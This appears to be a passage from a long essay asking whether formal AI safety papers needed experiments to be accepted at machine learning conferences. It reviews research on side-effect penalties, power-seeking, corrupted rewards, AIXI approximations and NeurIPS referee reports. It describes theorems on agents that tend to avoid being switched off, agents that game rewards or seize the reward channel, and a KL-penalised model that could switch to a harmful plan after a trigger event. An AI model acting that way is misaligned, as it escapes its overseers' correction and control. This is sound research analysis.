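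The remedy is to replace γᴺ with γ^max(N, N′), where N′ is the number of steps the goal would take from the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The agent then gains nothing by making a goal easier than it would have been by default. The paper proves that in a deterministic world no policy earns more of the extra reward than doing nothing, because N then equals N′ and the agent receives the full amount for every goal. It also gives the first formal definition of an incentive to interfere.

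The experiments were still gridworlds. The new ones were versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls. The numbers are harmful acts per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
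| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| The same, approximated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Even a small grid with three boxes was therefore too large for the exact method. If the NeurIPS referees wanted evidence that the method scaled, very little was enough for them.

The theory also led to an objection to the stepwise baseline. In the example, an agent opens its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. A broken vase is then the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the baseline in which the agent never acts. But two years earlier, an agent with that baseline and a closely related penalty had put the rescued vase back on the belt, and the main 2020 experiments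 did not include that test. Alexander Turner told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that he knew of no clean way to keep the benefits of the stepwise baseline without the door problem.

Attainable utility preservation went in the other direction. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. They wrote that the existing penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. The earlier gridworlds had dozens of states and SafeLife has billions, so they couldn't give each state its own random reward. Instead, they trained a network to compress the screen into a single number and used that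 number as the only auxiliary goal.

The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and none for leaving fragile green patterns alone. Turner and colleagues compared it with an agent that the standard algorithm PPO had trained on the points alone:

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Points, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | higher |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
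| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

The researchers tuned their settings on the first task only, which makes the other results more convincing. However, they tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight per set. A much cruder penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than theirs in two of the tasks where little changes by itself. It failed where new cells appear at random, and agents trained with it usually earned no points.

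The main theoretical result is a short proposition in an appendix. If the agent can undo a change in k steps, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the change alters the highest attainable total of those rewards by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97, that limit is about 4.7 for a change that takes five steps to undo, while a permanent change could alter the total by up to 33. The penalty therefore leaves the agent mostly free to move a crate that it can move back.

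The experiment also produced a result that the theory had not predicted. More auxiliary goals had meant fewer side effects in small grids, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and four or eight did worse. Turner and colleagues did not know why. They suspected that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so a single goal represents the rest well.

The work on attainable utility fits the common account fairly well, because the NeurIPS version differed from the ethics conference version mainly by adding a large deep reinforcement learning experiment. The later version of the relative reachability work still used small gridworlds and mainly added a definition and a theorem, so it fits the account badly.

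Neither version specifies how large the penalty should be. In SafeLife, an agent stopped moving entirely when λ was too large. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Turner raised a more basic doubt with Filan, saying that even if an AI's impact could be reliably limited, competing firms would each be tempted to raise the limit a little.

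### Why most goals favour staying alive

Turner also said on AXRP that when he wrote the first paper on attainable utility, he could not formally explain why preserving random goals should protect the right one. He wrote the next paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), to find out. It examined what most goals have in common, and in particular whether most give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

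The argument is about symmetry, and three outcomes are enough to explain it. In the video game Pac-Man, suppose the player can go left and die at once to a ghost, or go right and end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Take any three different values, say 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to the outcomes in every possible order:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | die |
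| 10 | 0 | 5 | die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survive |

Whenever an assignment of values makes dying best, swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry makes surviving best. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour survival as death. Swapping the ghost with the apple instead gives a second set that favours survival, which is why the ratio here is two to one. The argument works for any values, so it needs no assumption about how likely each value is.

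The theorems extend this to any finite MDP in which the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward then tends to choose the action with the larger set of outcomes. Being switched off is usually a single state the agent can never leave, while staying on leads to many others, so most reward functions favour staying on.

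Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average success across many goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the best total discounted reward from s, and the average runs over reward functions. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no choices has power ½, because the agent has to take what it gets. With n lasting outcomes to choose from, the agent takes the best of n random numbers, which averages n/(n + 1). Choosing between the cherry and the apple is thus worth ⅔.

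NeurIPS published the paper at its main conference in 2021. It has definitions, theorems and worked examples, but no procedure for use and no experiments. This disproves the strong form of the common account, that formal AI safety papers needed runnable algorithms and experiments to be accepted at machine learning venues.

Turner explains an earlier version of the theory in a forum post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. That version assumes that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, which the published theorems don't require. The post also gives a counterexample to the idea that seeking power is always more likely to be optimal. For a particular skewed reward distribution and discount factor, a dead end has about a 91 per cent chance of being optimal, even though the other path keeps one more choice open.

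The obvious objection is that "most" gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards among the states, but designers don't shuffle rewards. A reward function for cleaning a room, shuffled over every possible arrangement of the room, would mostly reward arrangements that have nothing to do with cleanliness. The paper concedes that designers usually try to write good reward functions. Its result suggests what to expect of an arbitrary reward function, but leaves open whether carefully designed ones would be among the exceptions.

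Turner himself went further in May 2023, when he added a note to the forum post calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does. The theorems are about agents that choose the best policy for their reward function. In practice, reward is used to adjust a network during training, and the trained network need not be trying to obtain it.

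The doubtful step is from best policies to trained networks. The usual kind of experiment, computing the best policies for a thousand random reward functions in a gridworld, would have confirmed the theorem without exposing this problem. Testing the step would require training networks on many different rewards and seeing what they do.

### A video game that nobody ran

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) tried to fix the problem with more theory in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal and assumed only that someone can redirect it. A decision procedure takes some setting θ, such as a reward function. It is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever it favours A, a certain rearrangement of θ makes it favour B. If n different rearrangements do this without producing the same setting twice, then at least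 n times as many settings make the procedure favour B as make it favour A.

The 2021 paper guaranteed only "at least half" and left open whether more symmetry would give a larger share. More symmetry does give a larger share. In the 2021 paper's main example, at least three quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding the dead end, according to an appendix to the preprint of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. For Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli think the share of reward functions that favour immediate death could be as small as one in a million.

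They illustrate the theory with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that seeks out a favourite final screen will leave the room for most choices of favourite. They then argue about learning algorithms. The well-known algorithm DQN explores too poorly ever to leave the first room, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. A better one might find the sword a few rooms away. If it stays for the key because keys are worth more, swapping the two values should send it out for the sword. (The paper also lists holding both items as a possible ending. That beats the key alone whenever both have positive value, so a perfect reward maximiser would leave anyway.)

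Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better training methods will be easier to redirect and will therefore produce agents that seek power more often. They didn't run any of these methods for the paper, and they call their analysis of the game semi-formal.

The result depends on which settings one rearranges. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is the only one of five first moves that doesn't kill the player. If the settings are rewards for the moves themselves, four in five settings favour a fatal move. If they are rewards for where the player ends up, most settings favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli say that only the second kind is worrying. They expect useful AI systems to be of that kind because people want to direct them towards outcomes, which is plausible but isn't part of the theorem.

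NeurIPS accepted this paper too, so a leading machine learning conference had accepted two theory papers on AI safety within two years, although the papers share two authors and address the same question. Both use standard MDPs and well-known video games, so the referees didn't have to learn an unfamiliar formalism such as AIXI. That may have helped the papers as much as an experiment would have.

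### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that have to do well by the true reward but see only an observed reward, which may be wrong. A program that evaluates the agent may contain a bug, or the agent may deceive its supervisor or take over the channel that delivers the reward. Such errors are harder to handle than ordinary noise, which averages out, because a corrupted reward can be wrong in the same direction every time.

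In general this is impossible. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any corruption is possible. Then the same observations fit a world with true rewards r and an opposite world with true rewards 1 − r, so the agent can never learn which one it is in. A policy that averages v in the first world averages 1 − v in the opposite one. If the best and worst possible averages in the first world are 0.9 and 0.1, the policy falls short of the best by 0.9 − v in the first world and by v − 0.1 in the opposite one. These shortfalls add up to 0.8, so the policy falls short by at least 0.4 in one of the two worlds.

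The paper offers two remedies, one of which is to optimise less hard. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 states are worthless but show a reward of 1, and that 100 others truly give at least 0.9. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward will settle in a worthless state. An agent that picks at random among the 110 states that show at least 0.9 will get an average true reward of at least about 0.82. This method, called quantilisation, works only if corrupt states are rare and good states are fairly common.

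The other approach is to give the agent evidence about a state from outside that state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so if the state is corrupt, the agent has nothing to check the reward against. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent gets evidence about the same state from 2q + 1 different states, most of that evidence is correct. On this basis, the paper concludes that learning from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning are safer than assistance games.

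A small gridworld simulation accompanies the theorems. Some squares showed a higher reward than the real goals, but their true reward was zero. The Q-learning agent went to these squares, while quantilising agents collected more true reward. The simulation confirms that quantilising works where its assumptions hold, but it can't support the impossibility theorem, which covers every policy and every kind of corruption.

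IJCAI published both the paper and "The Off-Switch Game" in 2017. Only one had a simulation, so the conference evidently did not require simulations.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a preprint from the same year by Leike, Martic, Krakovna and five colleagues, by contrast has runnable tests but no theorems. The eight kinds of test include interruptions, side effects and reward gaming. In one, an agent is rewarded for tomatoes that look watered, and it can either water them or step on a square that makes them all look watered. Each test has the hidden performance measure that Krakovna and colleagues later used to tune their penalties. Two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, did not solve the tests satisfactorily, which is unsurprising where the reward itself is wrong.

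The two NeurIPS papers on side effects still cited "AI Safety Gridworlds" as a preprint three years later, though it may never have been submitted to a conference. It was influential because later papers used it. It supplied the grid in which the agent pushes a box into a corner, and Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used it as their example of a toy environment that SafeLife should replace.

### Running a version of AIXI

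AIXI can't run, so experiments have to use a modified version of it. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, by Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and three colleagues, replaced the two parts of AIXI that make it impossible to run. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2011, after a shorter version at AAAI.

Instead of all programs, their agent considers all prediction trees up to some depth. A tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and may look further back in some cases than in others. There are 26 trees of depth at most three and 458,330 of depth at most five. A method called context tree weighting averages over all of them without listing them. At each node of the largest tree it computes

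P = ½ · P(stop here) + ½ · P(left branch) · P(right branch),

where P(stop here) is the probability of the data if the tree looks back no further. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so the work grows with the depth and not with the number of trees. For planning, the agent samples possible futures and explores the promising ones more, as Go programs did at the time.

The agent learned from experience alone to play several small games well, including tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker. It also improved at a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only its surroundings, but it didn't master the game. The experiments show that AIXI's general design can be scaled down to something useful. However, AIXI's guarantees don't apply to the agent, because it assigns zero probability to any world that no tree of limited depth can describe. The paper is about learning in general, not safety,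 so it is only an indirect test of the common account.

In 2017, IJCAI published a survey by John Aslanides, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that included experiments on agents related to AIXI. The three researchers tested several of these agents in small gridworlds, where each agent considered only a short list of possible worlds, and released the code. Thompson sampling did worse than the AIXI-like agent, although it has the better long-run guarantee. Such a guarantee implies little about the first few hundred steps, so a simple experiment was a useful warning.

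Michael Cohen, whose unambitious agent nobody could run, later combined this kind of theory with a test on a language model in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, an October 2024 preprint written with Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper concerns a common safeguard in training chatbots. Engineers first train a base model to imitate human text, then train it further for reward and penalise it for straying from the base model. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the new model often does things to which the base model assigns low probability.

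The paper argues that this fails if the base model is a good Bayesian imitator, because such a model is never sure what a person would do in a situation it has not seen before. It gives some weight both to the hypothesis "acts like the person" and to "acts like the person until some new event, then follows a certain simple plan". If the second takes 30 more bits to describe, it starts with about 2⁻³⁰ of the first one's weight. The two make the same predictions until the event happens, so no evidence before then can lower that share. An agent that adopts the plan after the event therefore receives a total penalty of at most about 30 × log 2, or 21, however long it continues. Over 10,000 words that is 0.002 per word, which a modest reward would outweigh.

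Cohen and his colleagues then trained a language model for reward under such a penalty. They concede that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, and claim only that the results make it plausible that the theory matters in practice. That is fair, since a language model is not a Bayesian mixture over programs and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. The experiment therefore addresses a part of the argument that the proof doesn't cover, unlike the ten points from a leaderboard in Cohen's earlier work. Their proposed remedy, replacing the base model with an imitator that asks for help when unsure, is still theoretical.

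## What the referees wrote

Referee reports are the most direct evidence of whether a missing experiment counted against a paper, and NeurIPS has published many of them. Several referees report on each submission, the authors reply, and the referees may then revise their reports and scores. A senior researcher, called the area chair, weighs the reports and recommends a decision. For 2020, NeurIPS also published the area chairs' summaries (meta-reviews). The scores are missing, except where a referee mentions one.

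### Toy experiments and requests for real ones

The 2016 assistance game paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a gridworld experiment, but the referee who cared most about experiments wanted a "real experimental result" to show that the model works in practice, and complained that the paper used no real data. Another referee asked whether teaching had helped only because the robot saw a single demonstration. This was a good question, since an expert who walks straight to the best spot reveals little in one path but might reveal more in several paths from different starting points.

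The theorems did not impress the referees much. One found them "quite straightforward" and another thought they were not particularly deep. A third doubted the novelty of the whole contribution and thought the proof of the reduction to one player was wrong or unclear. In that proof the robot simulates the coordinator, and the referee objected that the coordinator also issues rules for the human. The objection does not invalidate the reduction, because the robot only has to work out which rule the coordinator would issue, and it sees everything the coordinator sees. But another referee also called the proofs hand-wavy, so the complaint that the proof was unclear was probably fair.

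Three of the four referees praised the model itself. One of them wrote that the paper's main value depended on how realistic and important the model was, and wanted a motivating example long before page 6.

All three referees of the 2017 paper on inverse reward design by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the problem interesting. One called the formulation elegant and recommended acceptance, but said the experiments were the main thing to improve. This referee accepted the gridworlds as illustrations but wanted the method tested on a real task, with a reward function that came from a person.

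Another referee could not follow the central equation. Inverse reward design has two normalising constants, Z(w), which covers all possible proxies, and the usual one in Bayes' rule, which covers all possible true rewards. The referee expected the second and found a description of the first. They suspected that only the notation was wrong and that the experiments had probably used the right formula, but wrote that they could not assess this. The working experiment did not settle the doubt about the mathematics, but after the authors explained the section, the referee understood it much better and changed the score, presumably upwards.

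### An impossibility result about human preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) has no experiments, and NeurIPS accepted it three years before it accepted the paper on power-seeking. It is about what a robot can learn from watching a person who makes mistakes. The robot sees only the person's policy π, and has to infer from it both her reward function R and her planner p, which is the way she turns her wishes into actions. The planner and the reward function together produce the policy, so p(R) = π.

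Suppose a woman picks cake over salad every day. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this:

- She prefers cake and picks what she prefers.
- She prefers salad and picks what she likes least.
- She has no preference and picks cake out of habit.

All three predict the same choices forever, so more observation doesn't help. Suppose her preferred dish is worth 1 and the other 0. Then a robot that chooses a dish for her must lose at least ½ on average in one of the first two cases, by nearly the same argument that Everitt and colleagues used about corrupted rewards.

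An obvious response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest description in some programming language, and shows that three degenerate pairs of planner and reward are always among the simplest. In the first, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. In the second, the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the person does, and the planner maximises it. In the third, the reward is −1 for doing what she does, and the planner minimises it. Each pair needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines.

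The degenerate pairs are longer than the true pair by at most a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on the person, because anyone who has the true pair can compute her behaviour from it and then build a degenerate pair from that behaviour. The same limit applies to the reverse of the true pair, in which she wants the opposite of what she really wants and always plans to fail.

The paper also argues that the true pair is considerably longer, because it contains information that her behaviour doesn't, such as which choices were lapses. Suppose her behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe and the information about lapses takes 200 more. A prior that halves with every extra bit then favours a degenerate pair over the true one by a factor of about 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰. To do better, the robot needs an assumption about people that it can't get from observing their choices, for instance that they rarely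 pick what they like least.

### Is this measure of simplicity computable?

The K(ν) in AIXI's weights is not computable for any ordinary programming language. It is the same kind of quantity as the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could calculate this complexity. A slightly longer program, of perhaps 11,000 bits, could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But by definition no program shorter than a million bits prints that string, so the program that calculates complexity cannot exist.

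Kolmogorov complexity is limit-computable, however. A procedure can start with the length of a program that contains x and prints it as its estimate, run all shorter programs in parallel, and lower the estimate whenever it finds a shorter program that prints x. The estimate can fall only finitely many times and ends at the right value.

NeurIPS accepted a safety theorem about a quantity that can't be computed, and none of the three referees mentioned this. The theorem only compares lengths, so its proof doesn't require calculating one.

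### The reports on the impossibility result

One referee did object to the missing experiments. They wrote that the claims about human irrationality lacked "any experimental clues" and that no human performed any task in the paper. They also doubted the paper's impact because it offered few solutions. They added that researchers already knew inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous and that the usual methods perform well enough.

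The last point is right if the robot only has to imitate the person, since every compatible pair of reward and way of choosing gives the same behaviour. But the pair matters if the robot uses the inferred reward to do better than she does. For example, a robot that infers that she prefers salad and always chooses badly will bring her salad.

Another referee summarised both theorems accurately, praised their generality, and rated the paper's quality, originality and significance as excellent. The referee complained only about typos and a function that they found confusing but eventually understood.

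The most technical report came from a referee who liked the main insight but thought the paper hadn't adequately supported it. The referee pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the first theorem, and that the second relied on a strong assumption. The information in the true pair had to exceed the description of the behaviour by more than 5C bits, where C is a constant that covers all the "few extra lines". The referee suspected that the authors had chosen the 5 to make the proof work. C might also be large, the referee noted, in which case "among the simplest" would mean little, because the group of simplest pairs grows about sixteenfold with every bit of C. The referee asked for an upper limit on C. The authors' reply convinced the referee that the assumption was reasonable, and the referee raised the paper's score but still saw little novelty in the first theorem.

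The referee wanted better theory, specifically a justified assumption and a bound on a constant, and an experiment would have supplied neither. The acceptance of the power-seeking papers was also not a fluke, since NeurIPS had accepted this theory paper on safety, by different authors, well before.

### What happens to things a reward function leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who mentions only some of the things she cares about. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2020, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell posted it as a preprint in February 2021.

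In the model, the state of the world is a list of L numerical attributes, and the designer's utility rises with each of them. She gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. Because resources are limited, the robot can raise those J attributes further by letting the others fall. The proxy doesn't penalize this, so the robot drives the other attributes down to their lower limits.

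Take a recommender system that the designer rewards for time spent on a website, when she also cares about users' wellbeing. Suppose her utility is simply time plus wellbeing. The first extra unit of time costs half a unit of wellbeing, the second costs one, the third one and a half, and so on. After k units, wellbeing has fallen by k(k + 1)/4, and her utility has changed by

k − k(k + 1)/4 = k(3 − k)/4.

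The first unit of time makes her better off by 0.5, and after three units she is back where she began. After ten, she has lost 17.5, and after a hundred she has lost 2,425. Her utility can fall without limit if wellbeing has no lower limit. The proxy was useful at first and became harmful only because the robot kept optimising it.

The paper offers two remedies. The robot can hold constant every attribute the proxy doesn't mention, or the designer can keep replacing the proxy. In the second case, the designer names the attributes that matter most at that moment, the robot takes a small step, and she updates the list. If the steps are small enough, each one improves her true utility. In the example, a designer who checked after every unit would stop the robot after the second.

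### "More theory papers such as this"

Four referees reported on *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, and none gave the lack of experiments as a reason to reject it. In the field for comments on correctness, one referee said that the paper appeared to be correct, then added "There are no empirical results". This seems to be a neutral observation.

The referees objected mostly to the assumptions. The referee who made that note translated the theorems into ordinary English, and several then sounded nearly obvious. One became the statement that small enough steps uphill always lead upwards. The referee thought simple results were fine in a paper meant to build intuition, but this paper looked more general than it was. They rated it moderately below the acceptance bar and suggested giving each attribute a fixed weight in the utility function, using a convex constraint and adding pictures. (The recommender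 example above follows the first two suggestions.) A different referee found the main result obvious and wanted the authors to justify their model of human preferences, since any realistic problem has millions of states.

Another referee criticised the remedies, objecting that holding unmentioned attributes constant is often a bad idea in a changing world. If a tree grows in the garden and the proxy doesn't mention its height, the robot will have to keep cutting it back. This is the same incentive to interfere that makes an agent take sushi off a conveyor belt. Choosing the most important attributes at each step also requires knowing the true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could simply give it to the robot.

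One referee rejected the premise, arguing that the model assumes an AI system able to take arbitrary actions, that no such system existed, and that perhaps none ever would. They also doubted that one number can capture human preferences. This supports Hadfield-Menell's recollection that some researchers resisted the subject itself. A gridworld experiment probably would not have answered these objections.

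In their reply, the authors promised the simpler model, short proofs in the main text, and a running example about a recommender system, but no experiment. The referee who had asked for the simpler model raised their score to 7 and wrote that "long-term safety work should be publishable in Neurips too". The referee who had rejected the premise also raised their score, because the new framing could tie the paper to a near-term problem. The referee who had criticized the remedies was not persuaded and left their score unchanged.

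The area chair recommended acceptance, wrote that the technical contributions outweighed the doubts about present-day applications, and asked for "more theory papers such as this" that formalise accepted lore. This directly contradicts the common account, though it is only one area chair's opinion.

### Where experiments changed a referee's mind

The best evidence for the weak form comes from the same conference. The authors of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) submitted it without an experimental section. It gives one mathematical form to many kinds of human feedback, such as demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and pressing an off switch. In each case the person picks an option c from a set of choices, and a "grounding" function ψ translates the option into robot behaviour. The person then chooses like the noisily rational human of the off-switch game:

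P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

where r is her reward function and β measures how reliably she chooses.

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug, a person can let it continue or switch it off, and β = 1. Continuing is worth −2 to her if she minds the robot crossing the rug and +2 if she doesn't, while stopping is worth 0 either way. She then switches it off with probability 0.88 if she minds and 0.12 if she doesn't. A robot that initially assigned equal probability to both possibilities will assign 0.88 to her minding after she switches it off. The paper also treats her choice of feedback type as evidence. If she could have nudged the robot onto a different path but switched it off instead, she probably saw no good path nearby.

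Two referees wanted more than a formalism. One wrote that the best formalisms reveal what is missing, as the periodic table does with elements, but that this one had revealed no new method, and thought a more mature paper would develop or test the techniques it left to future work. The other wrote that "There is no empirical evaluation", but conceded that perhaps there could be none, because a framework is a tool for thinking. That referee suggested training a simple agent on each type of feedback.

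The authors added experiments and analyses in their reply, and the referee with the periodic table then recommended acceptance. The new experiments clearly helped to win over this referee, although the analyses may have mattered as much. Another referee lowered their score from 8 to 7 during the same discussion. In the meta-review of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the area chair supported acceptance because the framework helps researchers compare existing methods and because the idea that the choice of feedback type is itself informative was new and useful. The meta-review does not mention the experiments.

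### Two papers on side effects

NeurIPS also accepted two papers on side effects in 2020, and their referees valued theory very differently. Krakovna and colleagues had tested their future-task reward only in gridworlds. One referee asked whether this was usual in the field or whether the authors should have used more complex environments. Another didn't consider this a major point because they saw the contribution as "the conceptual analysis". The authors replied that gridworlds were common in this research area and cited papers at ICLR, IJCAI and a conference on AI ethics, but added no larger environment. According to the area chair's summary, the reply satisfied the referees who had worried about the gridworlds, and all of them agreed that NeurIPS should accept the paper.

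A third referee did ask for an algorithm. The notation was so crowded that they couldn't tell what the method was, and they wanted a box listing the steps. The authors added one, which satisfied the referee. This was a request for clarity, and a method that nobody could run on a large problem could still meet it. The same referee worried that an agent would never use an egg for breakfast in case somebody later wanted a cake. The authors answered that the weight on future tasks has to be low enough for the agent to finish its present one, but the designer still has to find that weight.

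The SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues had a section of theorems when it was reviewed, and most of its five referees saw little use for them. One did not find the results "illuminating at all". Another examined the claim that the penalty for ordinary movement is small. In the general case, the paper proved only that the penalty is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 or more when γ is at least 0.95. A third wrote that the theory added little insight to the experiments.

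The area chair recommended accepting the paper by Turner and colleagues for its empirical results. One referee called it ground-breaking because it showed strong results on a task that was not a toy problem, and raised their score from 7 to 8 after the authors' reply. Another said that scalability had long been a worry for side-effect penalties. Two thought the paper merely applied an existing technique to an existing environment. The area chair also relayed a suggestion to drop the theory section, and the published paper has its main proposition in an appendix.

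The reports on SafeLife fit the common account best. The referees accepted the experiment and would have been content to see the mathematics left out. But they objected that the mathematics was unclear and loosely connected to the experiment, so their verdict is weak evidence of how they would have judged a paper centred on a stronger theorem.

### A rejection for want of theorems

Reports on rejected papers are much harder to find, but one forum post, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, describes a rejection in detail. In it, the first author recalls submitting an early version of "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" to ICML 2018. That version studied an assistance game in which the human does not yet know what she likes. She suggests an action, the robot takes that action or a different one, and she learns from the result. The author trained the robot with deep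 reinforcement learning and tested it mainly on bandit problems, where the same few options come up repeatedly.

ICML rejected the paper. As the author remembers it, referees asked what the lessons were and whether any theorems supported them. They also found the experiments too narrow for such a general framework, and several misunderstood what the learning algorithm was for. The author then narrowed the paper to bandits and added theory, mainly a theorem that a robot may do badly forever if it ignores that the human is still learning. For example, if the robot takes her early choices for settled preferences and always serves the same one of two dishes, she never finds out that she would have liked the other better. HRI, a conference on human-robot interaction, accepted this version for 2019.

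In a second post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, the author judges that much of the paper beyond its main contributions, including theorems, served as "proof of work" to get readers to take those contributions seriously. If so, authors may add theory to satisfy referees, just as they are commonly thought to add experiments.

This is the opposite of what the common account predicts, but the evidence is weak. The author wrote the first version in a hurry, is recalling the reports years later, and names the conference as ICML in one post and ICLR in the other. In addition, the accepted version was submitted to a smaller conference outside machine learning.

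### Realism, assumptions and the missing rejections

At least one referee for each of the seven NeurIPS papers wanted something closer to real use, such as human participants, a richer environment or a link to present systems. Four of the seven already had experiments at submission, so including a gridworld did little to prevent this complaint. The other three were accepted despite having no experiments at submission. Complaints about assumptions were just as widespread, and may partly reflect the same wish, since a referee who wants an experiment may also call the model unrealistic.

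However, NeurIPS accepted all seven papers, so their reports are limited evidence. If referees rejected other theory papers for lacking experiments, and the conference did not publish those reports, readers would see only reports on papers that were accepted because nobody raised the objection or others found it unpersuasive. The published reports would therefore look much like these even if the weak form were true.

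ICLR is a better place to test the weak form because it publishes its reports on rejected papers as well as accepted ones. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) was an oral presentation there, so somebody rated it highly, but that doesn't show whether its small simulation mattered. A fair test would count how often referees gave missing experiments as a reason against acceptance, both for the formal safety papers that ICLR rejected and for those it accepted.

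## What conference statistics and participants' accounts can show

If machine learning referees disliked theory in general, theory papers should have a lower acceptance rate than other papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives the newest overall acceptance rate, 24.5 per cent (5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions), but no separate rate for theory papers.

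ICML did break down its 2010 decisions by subject. These are some of the figures for papers by their primary subject:

| Primary subject | Accepted | Submitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep architectures | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Multi-agent and cooperative learning | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Bayesian inference | 7 | 16 | 44% |
| Learning theory | 6 | 15 | 40% |
| Optimisation algorithms | 9 | 25 | 36% |

Learning theory had one of the eight highest acceptance rates in the full table. ICML accepted 31 per cent (15 of 49) of the papers with learning theory as a primary or secondary subject.

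The table shows no sign of a bias against theory, but the numbers are small. If every paper had a one-in-four chance of acceptance, six or more of 15 would still get in about 15 per cent of the time. The table also dates from a time when only ten papers had deep architectures as their main subject. Learning theory is mostly about how well algorithms learn from data, which ICML referees already cared about. An assistance game paper would more likely have been filed under multi-agent learning.

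The written rules don't disfavour theory either. As the first section described, NeurIPS now tells referees not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments. In 2014, its referees commented on quality, clarity, originality and significance. Experiments were not a separate heading, but a referee could count a lack of them against a paper's quality or significance.

NeurIPS also gives prizes to theory. NeurIPS (2025) lists the theory of diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, among the topics of its seven best papers and runners-up. But diffusion models are widely used, and few formal safety papers can offer theory about a widely used technique.

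### What highly cited papers value

Abeba Birhane and five colleagues studied which qualities machine learning researchers present as virtues in their papers. According to Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), they took 100 of the most highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the values each expressed. Two people labelled 40 per cent of the papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so if two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed about 80 per cent of the time.

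Performance was the most common value. It appeared in 87 per cent of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites a 2021 version of the study. Generalisation, efficiency, interpretability and novelty were also common.

Researchers usually demonstrate performance with experiments, so an emphasis on performance is what one would expect if the common account were true. However, the sample included only accepted papers that were cited unusually often. People cite a method when they use it, so highly cited papers would emphasise performance even if referees had no preference. Testing whether referees had one would require applying the same labels to rejected papers. A later study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), covers abstracts from more of computer science but leaves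 even the link between values and citations to future work.

### Two committees for the same papers

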